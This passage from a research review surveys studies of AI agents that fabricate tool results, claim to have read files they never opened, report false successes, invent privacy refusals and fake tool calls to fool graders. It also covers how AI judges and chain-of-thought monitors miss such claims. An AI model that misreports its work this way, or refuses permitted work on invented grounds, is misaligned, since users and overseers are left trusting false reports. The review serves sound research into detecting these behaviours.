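Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The instruction told the model to choose FAILED if the tool returned no usable value, for example if it returned an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87% (6 of 688). The change corrected 92 responses and made one worse.

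They think the status line works because it names a state of failure. A model told to answer from the tool's value has no approved alternative when there is no value, and the status line provides one. Telling the model to check the reply without naming an alternative left 6.54% of responses dishonest. Replacing the instruction to use the tool's value with an instruction to check it left 4.51%. They also audited nine frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found that none of the standard prompts explained what to do when a tool fails.

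This explanation is plausible, but besides naming a state, the status line lists nearly the same failures that the test contains, so the model has a guide to what to look for. The model also writes the status line before the answer, and once it has written FAILED, it is unlikely to invent a balance. This would be the self-conditioning described earlier, but here it helps the user. The comparisons don't show how much the name, the list and the order each contribute.

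The status line was less effective with the standard prompts of real frameworks. The dishonest rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. Sethi and colleagues also tested three other models, but they replaced the status line with an instruction to verify the tool's output, so the evidence for the line comes from one model.

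Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the model under test, judged the responses, and one person checked 30 of them. Judging models can be poor at this kind of work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that no judge tested on one set of agent tasks scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims of success, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sethi and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it saw both the failed reply and a description of the tool's purpose.

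A bigger gap in the evidence is that every tool call in the test fails. A model that always wrote FAILED, even when given a usable balance, would get full marks. Sethi and colleagues report that more than 99% of FAILED declarations came with an honest report, and suggest that software could read the line to detect failures. But because FAILED is always the right declaration in this test, the figure doesn't measure how often the line would raise a false alarm. Measuring that would require matching items in which the tool works.

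### The evidence contract

Zhu and colleagues compared three instructions on 100 tasks in which the model sees a tool fail. The tasks cover pages that won't load, missing attachments, crashed programs, refused permissions and out-of-date data. Six models answered each task twice under each instruction, and people scored all 3,600 responses.

The baseline instruction asks for an accurate and helpful response. The transparency instruction also forbids unsupported claims to have seen, checked or finished something, and asks the model to state the limitation and suggest a next step. The evidence contract requires four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. After a crashed test run, a model might fill them in like this (an invented example):

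- **Status:** not completed.
- **Evidence:** the test program crashed before any test ran.
- **Limitation:** it is unknown whether the code passes.
- **Next action:** install the missing package and run the tests again.

False success here means claiming without support that an unavailable action, check or task succeeded. A fabricated detail is a specific value, quotation or observation that requires evidence the model never received.

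| Instruction | False success | Fabricated detail | Useful response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Transparency | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Evidence contract | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The contract also gave more consistent results across models. With the transparency instruction, false success ranged from 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3, but with the contract no model exceeded 2%. Like the status line, the contract gives the model a place to report failure. Because it also changes the wording and layout, Zhu and colleagues say they can't tell which part helps.

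The rise in useful responses is less impressive than it looks. Every task is blocked, so suggesting a next step is about the most useful thing a model can do, and the contract requires one. This experiment also had no control tasks with working tools, so a contract that led models to list imaginary limitations after a successful test run would not have lost any points. Scorers could also recognize the contract from its four fields, and Zhu and colleagues don't report having a second person score the same responses.

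An instruction not to make up data can only help if the model can tell that something has gone wrong. Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the system refused permission to read a file, but went from 38% to 40% when the tool returned partial data.

### Why results after a visible error differ

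Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest responses after a visible error when the model was told to use the tool's value. Zhu and colleagues found false success in 22.8% of baseline responses, even though the failure was visible.

User pressure accounts for most of that difference. Zhu and colleagues divided their tasks equally among five kinds of request: neutral ones, urgent ones, ones that mention an expected answer, ones that force the model to choose an answer, and ones that ask it to conceal the failure. For the three models they tested first, false success averaged 28.5% overall and 85.0% under forced choice. Forced choice makes up a fifth of the tasks, so it contributes 17.0 of the 28.5 points. Nearly all of the other 11.5 must come from requests to conceal the failure, because the rates for the remaining three kinds were close to zero. Sethi and colleagues used plain requests, and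 on those the two studies roughly agree.

Zhu and colleagues caution that each kind of request had its own 20 tasks, so the forced-choice tasks might have been harder in some other way. The results therefore don't prove that the wording caused the difference.

Two other studies found unsupported reports after visible errors without any such pressure. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools or unsuitable files. In one group of tasks, the file reader was broken and returned messages such as "Permission denied". On average, the models answered without mentioning the failure or disclosing another source in 62.5% of cases. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs after the system refused permission to read a file.

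| Study | Request | Unsupported reports after a visible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sethi and colleagues | Plain request for one value | 0.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Neutral, urgent or with an expected answer | Close to 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Forced choice | 85.0% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Plain task with several steps | 15.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Question about an unreadable file, often with a fixed answer format | 62.5% |

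The answer format explains some of the high rate in the last row. Many of the tasks required a multiple-choice letter or a small piece of structured data, which leaves little room to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95.0% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. This is better evidence than Zhu and colleagues' comparison between groups of tasks, because only the format changed. It also fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that demanding short answers doubled the rate of mirages. A format can therefore act as a forced choice even if the user didn't intend to apply pressure.

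About half or more of the failures still went unreported without the format. The system prompt may be a cause, since Guo and colleagues used the standard smolagents prompt, which includes the phrase "Don't give up!" But Sethi and colleagues also tested the smolagents prompt and found no dishonest responses after a server error or a timeout.

A more likely reason is how easily the model can find or guess an answer by other means. A model can't guess the balance of a fictional account, but it has general knowledge about things like drug doses, which Guo and colleagues asked about. Their agents could also search the web. In another group of tasks, they left a readable file with a similar name beside the unreadable one, and on average the models used it without saying so 53.6% of the time. The agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested could try other files and tools after a refusal. Some of the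 answers in their 15.3% may also be ordinary mistakes, because they counted any wrong answer stated as fact as fabrication.

Fabrication rates also differ between models. In Kaynar and colleagues' comparison of replies, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after receiving an explicit denial, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs. Researchers could test these explanations directly by putting the fictional bank balances into a multiple-choice format, then repeating the test with facts that a model could plausibly guess.

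In the most serious cases that Guo and colleagues describe, agents fabricated the document they were asked to download. When agents had no download tool, they wrote a file themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download in 22% of runs. The figure was 45% when the document didn't exist. These counts include only files and reports with no hint that the content was made up. GPT-5 never passed off a made-up file in this way when the document didn't exist, but it failed to report 62.5% of file-reading failures, so a model that is honest about one kind of failure may not be honest about another.

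### Invented safety refusals

A model can also withhold an answer for a reason it has made up. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Meta simulated business tools that reported success but returned empty, null, malformed or incomplete data. With a neutral prompt, only one of 396 valid responses (0.25%) was an unfaithful refusal. When Singh added a line telling the models to prioritize privacy and not to share restricted information, the count rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. For example, one model said it couldn't provide a patient's allergy history because of "privacy and security protocols", when the tool had returned nothing usable.

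Such a refusal can hide a fault for a long time because it looks to the operator like a safety rule working correctly. Some of the 15 may be faithful, though. A model that has just been told not to share confidential information might have withheld the allergy history even if the tool had returned it. That would be excessive caution, but the stated reason would be real. Running the same prompts with working tools would distinguish the two cases.

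Sethi and colleagues had a related problem with the 336 items they set aside. Their judge had labelled some refusals on these items as unfaithful, but a person checked ten of them and found that none was, because the tool didn't offer what the user wanted. A judge therefore needs information about what each tool can do before it can label a refusal false.

Singh also reports that 56.6% of responses under the neutral prompt were fabrications, far more than Sethi and colleagues found, but Singh's definition is much wider. It counts telling the user that no profile data is available for an account after the tool returned an empty or null result. If the tool reports success and returns an empty list, that is a fair conclusion, even if a careful assistant would add that the lookup may have failed. The 56.6% is better understood as the share of responses that didn't mention a possible fault.

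### Unsignalled failures in commercial services

The failures in most of these experiments are artificial, but commercial services also fail without signalling it. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent requests to live services through Monid, a company that gives access to many of them. On one service for finding people by job, a search for the seniority level "vp" returned 28,417 results, but the same search with "vice_president" returned none. Both replies were marked as successful, so the second looks as if no such people exist.

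*SilentProbe* then gave 12 models ordinary search tasks. When the documentation gave only one example of the accepted terms for a field, the models chose a term that the service didn't recognize in all 88 attempts. In a further test, 94 runs ended with an empty result. The models told the user that there were no matches, or none they could find, in 41% of these runs, and invented a figure in 12%. One answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, without saying that the number hadn't come from the search. In 11 runs the model tried other terms, but none worked.

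Only the invented figures are clearly fabricated references. A model that reports no matches after an empty search has described the result it received, but that result was misleading. The remedy was to put the full list of accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description, after which the models chose an unrecognized term in 0 of 89 attempts. If a model still picks a wrong term, software can check it against the list and return an error that names the valid ones, so the failure is signalled. Li, Guo and their co-authors have ties to Monid, and the tests with models covered only three of its suppliers, so it's hard to say how common the problem is elsewhere.

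### Supplying the missing evidence

Models seldom invent tool output when the tool works. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in which a working tool returned a surprising value, such as a share price unlike the one a model might remember. Models added invented details to the tool's output in 0.13% to 2.42% of these tasks and skipped the tool in 12% to 29%. One small model that Soni left out of the ranking, glm-4-9b, fabricated references in several cases by naming a tool as the source of plausible values, although it had made no valid tool calls.

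*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tests whether a model will withdraw an unsupported claim once the evidence arrives. The model sees a table of five candidates and has to say whether exactly one qualifies. One entry that could change the answer is marked as not supplied. The instructions explain that this means unknown, not false, and the model may look up the entry once.

The open model Qwen3-32B named a winner without looking it up in 33 of 512 responses. Bronder restored each of those 33 conversations to the point where the model had made its claim and continued it with one of three lookup results. The three results had the same format and length and differed only in one character, a code that the prompt had already explained.

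| Lookup result | Claims withdrawn |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence against the claim | 33 of 33 |
| Evidence for the claim | 0 of 33 |
| No information | 0 of 33 |

The codes changed meaning between prompts, so the model couldn't have succeeded by reacting to a particular letter. It responded correctly to real evidence every time, but it never reconsidered when given an extra turn with an uninformative result. Forcing an agent to check its work may therefore achieve little if the check returns no useful information.

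This matches what Ortega and colleagues expected of a model that treats its own words as evidence. It doesn't prove that explanation, since the model might have had the same reasons for its answer as before.

Bronder also built an automatic check that tries every possible value for the missing entry. If the correct answer depends on that value, the software fetches the entry and prompts the model again. In a separate set of 64 cases, the model made 21 unsupported claims, 11 of which happened to be right. After the check, all 64 answers were correct and supported. The method requires a table with one clearly marked gap, which few real documents have.

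The failure was inconsistent, since 29 of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported claim did so in only one of two attempts. Google's Gemma 4 looked up the missing entry in all 512 of its responses, so it had no unsupported claims to correct. Every correction Qwen made was to withdraw a claim. Bronder did not test whether a model that had wrongly declined to name a winner would name one once it received the evidence.

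## Comparing agents' reports with their logs

Researchers can also catch fabricated references by comparing what an agent says it did with the log of its actions, even when nothing is missing or broken.

In an early case, published in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce examined over 1,000 conversations with an early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In 71 transcripts it said it had used its own laptop, and when users challenged such claims it often invented further details to support them. A human programmer who had run the code might truthfully mention a laptop, so the model may have been continuing the text as such a person would. The researchers were looking for false statements, so the 71 transcripts don't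 show how often ordinary users would have encountered one.

A model without a code tool can't have run anything, so readers can reject those claims without a detailed log. Checking an agent that can open files and has opened some of them is harder.

### Five reviews with readable files

Smyth and colleagues' test suite, OverclaimBench (September 2026), covers this harder case. Each of its five tasks gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief:

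- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of the settings for a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files)

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. The tools work, and the prompt puts no pressure on the agent but includes a request to say how it scoped its review. Every folder fits into the context window of every commercial model tested. The largest folder takes up 76% of the smallest window, and the others take up 27% or less.

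The study ran 12 models 20 times on each task. The eight commercial models used their own companies' coding software, and the four open models used Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

After each run, software listed the files the agent or its subagents had touched. Under the rule described earlier, one line found in no other file was enough to count a file as touched. If any file was untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's final response alongside the list and chose one of three labels. The label was "explicit overclaim" if the agent claimed to have read everything, "admission" if it disclosed that it hadn't, and "omission" if it did neither.

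Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended in an explicit overclaim and 27.5% in an omission. Smyth and colleagues call both misleading, so they count 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs, as misleading. The last three columns of the table show shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Admission |
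| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18.0% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
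| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| All models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Models mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed a full review but usually didn't disclose that its review was incomplete, while Claude Opus 5 always either claimed a full review or disclosed that it hadn't done one. Some omissions seem carefully worded. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but compiling a file doesn't put its text in the agent's context, and the text of 85 files never entered it.

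The touch rule is lenient in most respects. Only 19.3% of runs read every line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. In one run that the rule counts as complete, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs and read 57% of the lines, but wrote that it had read them all.

The rule counts a file as untouched if an agent searches the whole folder for a suspicious phrase and the file doesn't contain it, because no line from that file reaches the context. Some of the 67.9% may therefore be reasonable reviews by search. Searching doesn't justify the explicit overclaims, because an agent gets that label only if it says it read the files in full.

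### A security audit with 59 unopened files

In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 told the user "I read the full service source", roughly 2,300 lines across about 100 files, and then listed the parts of the service it had covered. Its transcript contains lines from 41 of the 100 files, or 42% of the text. The agent implied that it had seen every file, but the transcript has nothing from 59 of them, so both conditions for a fabricated reference hold.

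The numbers in the claim were nearly right, since the service has 2,253 lines. An agent can get such numbers from a directory listing and a line count without opening any files, so accurate totals are not evidence that it read them. All the files together would have fit in this model's context window, since they total 17,381 tokens, under 2% of its capacity.

The four planted defects included full payment-card numbers that the service stored and returned, and password-reset links kept in a log. Three of the four were in files the agent never opened. Its brief mentioned none of them, so a user who trusted it would have had no reason to look again.

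In the most extreme published example, from the proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. The folder also held a log discussing 96 of the proofs individually, which the agent may have used to write a plausible brief. In another run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

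### Delegation and stronger models

An agent could hand parts of a long review to subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models. Half the runs required subagents and half prohibited them. The counts of misleading reports below are calculated from their published rates.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files touched, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
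| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports (of 600) | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation gave users better reviews and fewer misleading reports. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the agent almost never admitted it. Admissions fell from 66 to 12, and the share of incomplete reviews without an admission rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The main agent may not have known what its subagents had skipped. Delegation also changed which reviews stayed incomplete, and it may have completed the ones in which the agent would otherwise have admitted a gap. The rise therefore doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less honest.

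Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that stronger models' incomplete reviews were less likely to mislead. But stronger models do finish more reviews. In the main experiment, Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 25, which partly explains why Fable produced 40 misleading reports and Sonnet produced 62.

### Missed defects

Smyth and colleagues checked each report for every defect planted in its folder. The table groups these checks by what the agent did and said.

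| Kind of run | Defects missed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Omission | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admission | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

In runs with an explicit overclaim, agents missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs in which they touched every file. This is probably because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because of the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

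The agents that admitted their gaps missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where a wrong step is harder to spot than, say, a stored card number. These agents had also left files unopened, as they said. But a team that knows 113 proofs are unread can ask someone to read them, while it will probably sign off if it believes the review was complete. A score based only on defects found would rank the honest runs last, repeating the problem of grading that rewards a confident guess over an admission.

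### How far these rates apply

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out the behaviour. Simpler folders didn't reliably produce it, so they used larger ones with the evidence for a defect spread over several files, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Their rates therefore describe only long reviews with scattered evidence. They sensibly keep the folders private so that future models can't train on them, but this means other researchers need permission to repeat the test.

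The labels seem stable. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight more times, all eight labels matched for 91.1% of them, and most of the disagreements were between an explicit overclaim and an omission. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it doesn't show that a person would agree with it.

In short tasks, agents seldom claim work they haven't done. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four open models as assistants in a simulated bank, using 3,120 two-turn conversations. A search found explicit claims of completion without a matching action in only 0.1% of conversations. The agents had few steps to take and a tool for each, so there was little unfinished work to falsely report as done.

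The opposite error was more common. In 287 conversations an agent broke one of the bank's rules, and in 26.1% of those it also denied what it had just done. Typically the agent cancelled a loan after the 14-day limit, then told the customer that it couldn't cancel because the limit had passed. Someone reading only the conversation would record a correct refusal. Checking the log reveals these false denials in the same way it reveals fabricated references, although they are a different kind of error.

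Some of these denials have an innocent explanation. In one of Huyut's set-ups, the model writes its list of actions before its message to the customer. In several cases it corrected its date arithmetic halfway through the message, after it had already listed the cancellation. The customer's scripted second message also assumed a refusal, which may have prompted the denial.

### Claims contradicted by the final state

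An agent can take every action it reports and still fail, for instance by changing the wrong booking. Advani therefore compared agents' claims with the final state of the system they worked on. Advani calls a claim of completion a false success if the final state shows that the run failed.

Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Software compares the database at the end of each conversation with the correct one. Of 9,876 runs by models from eight families, 1,730 failed. In 616 of these failures, the closing message contained a phrase indicating completion, such as "has been processed", and no admission of failure. These false successes made up 35.6% of failures and 6.2% of all runs.

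The rate as a share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Written reasoning didn't prevent false claims by the Qwen model, which tended to use it to justify assuming that the action had worked instead of checking. The rate was 45% to 48% for the airline and the shop, but only 3% for the telecoms company. In the telecoms setting, the simulated customer can also inspect and change the system, so a false claim might be discovered during the conversation. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one of the three settings works this way.

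Not every false success in this sense is a fabricated reference. If an agent cancels the right booking but refunds the wrong amount, the run fails, and it can count as a false success even if the agent truthfully says that the booking "has been cancelled". Advani checked 200 of the failures by hand, and the word patterns gave the same label in 91.5% of cases. The patterns therefore sort closing messages fairly well, but they don't show which part of the task went wrong.

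A second data set does not rely on word patterns. In AppWorld, coding agents handle tasks such as payments and shopping, then write "success" or "fail" into a database. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure excludes agents that stopped without writing anything and two agent designs that always write "success". The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

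*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle long cases on behalf of patients, starts with the agents' claims. Two reviewers found 717 final summaries that clearly said the case was complete, and 233 of them (32%) came from unfinished runs. In 71% of the incomplete runs, the agent declared the case finished with required work still open, so running out of allowed steps was not the main reason cases were left unfinished.

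### Why AI judges miss false claims

Reading every transcript would take people too long, so a company might ask another AI model to do it. Advani gave five such judges transcripts from tau2-bench, using five different prompts. None scored above 0.65 on a measure of how often a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Giving judges the full specification of the correct outcome didn't raise the best score, and on AppWorld the best score was only 0.54.

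The judges seem to have relied on tone. Three of them rated the likelihood that a task was complete 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the closing message used confident language about completion, whether or not the task was complete. They also rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that falsely claimed success. AppWorld has no closing messages, and there the judges gave credit for long, complex sequences of actions, even if the agent had only looked things up.

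Advani also trained a simple detector on the words and word pairs in the transcripts. When each method could flag 10% of runs for a person to check, the detector caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The share of false successes in a test set equals

flag rate × precision / recall

where precision is the share of flagged runs that really are false successes and recall is the share of false successes that get flagged. Advani's figures give 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or 7%, for the detector, and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or 45%, for the judge. The two methods evidently faced different mixtures of runs. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of them can catch only 22%.

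The ranking score doesn't depend on the mixture, and the detector still scores higher on it, at about 0.83 to 0.64. But the detector scored below 0.70 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on the shop's, or the other way round. In a small trial, rewriting honest closing messages in a confident style changed both the detector's and the judges' verdicts in 20% to 25% of cases.

AI judges do much better when they only have to compare a message with a list of actions. Huyut showed two judges the actions the banking agents had executed and asked whether any message falsely claimed or denied an action. Huyut then labelled 100 conversations without seeing the judges' verdicts. On denials, agreement with Huyut's labels was 0.81 for one judge and 0.92 for the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was at most 0.09 on whether a message misrepresented the status of a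 request in some other way.

The judge in OverclaimBench had a similarly narrow task, because software had already identified which files the agent touched. Advani's judges had to decide whether the task had succeeded. They included older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer ones may do better. For now, it is safer for software to extract the record of actions and for the AI judge to interpret only the wording of the claim.

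### An audit of ten claimed fixes

People who check agents' claims can also get the check wrong. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) audited a coordinating agent's announcements on a live multi-agent platform. Ten announcements claimed a specific change to the platform's code. Lei and Lei looked for each change in the file the announcement named and couldn't confirm four of them.

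Those four cases are weaker evidence than they sound. In two, the code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a file of the right name in another directory. In the fourth, the code was present in the area searched, and the audit calls its own negative verdict "not reproducible". So the audit contains no clear case of a claimed fix that didn't exist. The announcements were unreliable about where to find the code, which is a fault, but a smaller one.

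Another of Lei and Lei's tests seems to have the order backwards. It requires the file's last modification to be no earlier than the announcement, so an agent that makes a fix and then announces it would fail. Lei and Lei also run the agent they audited. They describe it as operated by a human author but call two other agents LLM-based, so an AI model may not have written the announcements. The case study mostly shows how much a verdict can depend on where the checker looks.

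### Search agents that stop early

Search agents rarely report on their own work, but an answer can imply that the agent checked it. Suppose a user asks for a singer who was born in a certain town, won a certain prize and never acted in a film. An agent may find someone who meets the first two conditions and answer without checking the third.

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, tested this on 215 questions with at least three conditions each. For every candidate answer and condition, a model recorded whether the search results supported the condition, refuted it or left it unknown, and whether the agent's written reasoning affirmed it, denied it or didn't address it. The researchers call an answer underverified if the search results fail to support any of its conditions, even if the answer is right.

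The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but 52.1% of its answers were underverified. Because 19.1% were both correct and underverified, checking only whether answers were correct would not have revealed the missing verification in those cases. The underverification rates probably include some harmless cases, since an agent may be able to give a singer's birthplace correctly without searching for it.

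A bare assertion is a failure in which the agent says a condition holds without having found any evidence on it. This becomes a fabricated reference if the answer presents the condition as checked. In a premature exit, the agent never addresses the condition. Premature exits were less common for Tongyi DeepResearch than for a simpler agent built on the open model gpt-oss-20b (33% against 55%), but bare assertions were more common (20% against 7%). Tongyi DeepResearch, the better agent, addressed more of the conditions, but partly by asserting without evidence that they held.

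Ko and colleagues then gave agents a running checklist of which conditions the evidence supported. With the larger gpt-oss-120b, underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8% and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Merely forcing the agent to keep searching reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. The checklist made little difference to either measure for Tongyi DeepResearch. The accuracy gain is more convincing than the drop in underverified answers, because gpt-oss-120b both kept the checklist and scored how well the answers were verified.

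Agents also often misjudge when they have searched enough. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, they often stated that they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time after stopping on the first of 88 pages of results. An agent that stops there and says it has searched enough is making a bad judgement, but if it said it had compared all the options, that would be a fabricated reference, which could be detected from the log.

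### What a log leaves open

A log of tool calls can show that text reached an agent, but not whether the agent checked it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof containing a wrong step and asked it to sign the proof off. The transcript confirms that the file was in the model's context. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the wrong step in its correct form, as though the file had said that, and reported checking the argument line by line.

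A log also has to be one the agent can't write to, or it won't protect against false reports. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

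A log also cannot show whether the model represented its claim as false. In the security audit, Claude Fable 5 may have lost track of which files it had opened, or it may have represented internally that 59 were unread and still claimed to have read them.

Tests of honesty try to establish what a model believes separately from what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty apart from accuracy by first finding out a model's beliefs, then pressuring it to contradict them. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. OverclaimBench doesn't establish what models believe, so its results don't show how often they lie.

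An agent's written reasoning sometimes suggests whether it knew about a problem that it left out of its report. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied agents in workspaces where a planted file had the same name as a software library, so that a program could load the planted code by mistake. The code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of those transcripts, but mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports, and some of those reports falsely denied that the code had run. An agent that writes down a problem and then omits it from its report is less likely to have been unaware of it. However, an agent that expressed concern about a risk did not necessarily know that the code had run.

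Right after an agent falsely claims to have reviewed every file, researchers could ask it to list the files it opened. If it correctly named the 41 files, the information was available to it, and a lost record can't explain the false claim. Even then, the agent might have retrieved the list only because someone asked for it.

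## What is seen in systems in use

Nobody checks most real conversations against a log, so it is hard to know how often fabricated references occur in ordinary use. The main figures come from an automatic monitor at OpenAI, developers' complaints during coding sessions, and public bug reports. These figures count different things out of different totals, and all include other kinds of error.

### OpenAI's monitoring of real conversations

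Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI ran a monitor on a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor checked each model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for deception. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning variant of GPT-5.

OpenAI also tried the monitor on an internal collection of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, where its precision was about 81% and its recall about 84%. The precision may not carry over to real conversations, because it depends on how common deception is. Suppose the monitor catches 84% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If p is the true share of deceptive responses, the monitor flags a share of

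0.84p + 0.01(1 − p)

Setting this to 4.8% gives p = 4.6% for o3, and setting it to 2.1% gives p = 1.3% for GPT-5. Precision would be 80% for o3 but 53% for GPT-5, because GPT-5 is more honest and false alarms would therefore make up a larger share of its flags. The 1% false-alarm rate is invented, but any monitor with the same false-alarm rate for both models would have different precision for each.

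OpenAI's category is also wider than fabricated references, since it includes any answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning. OpenAI describes some of the cases as relatively minor. In one type, which was more common for GPT-5 than for o3, the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to, often when it had no relevant source to cite. An answer that only leaves out citations doesn't refer to anything unseen.

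On the other hand, the monitor probably misses some fabricated references, because it can only flag deception that leaves a trace in the chain of thought. If a model reasons about a missing photograph as though it were there, its chain of thought may look like an ordinary reading of an image. The true rate at which GPT-5 referred to unseen evidence could therefore be higher or lower than 2.1%.

### Complaints in coding sessions

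Developers often notice quickly when a coding agent has misreported something, and many say so in the chat. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched each session for misalignment, which the researchers define as a breakdown that the developer visibly objects to or corrects. It found 29,896 candidate episodes, then discarded those that the conversation didn't support in a second pass, leaving 16,118.

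In 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640, the agent had misreported the status of its own work, typically by claiming success too early. That percentage is a share of complaints. The 3,640 episodes came from at most 17.7% of sessions, and fewer if some sessions had more than one.

A comparison can reverse depending on whether misreporting is measured as a share of episodes or per message. Misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes when developers ran the agent from a command line and 20.36% when they used it in a code editor. But command-line sessions had fewer episodes of any kind per developer message (0.051 against 0.132). Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 1.4 episodes of misreporting per 100 messages on the command line and 2.7 in the editor. Command-line users tend to hand over larger tasks, though, so one message may cover much more work.

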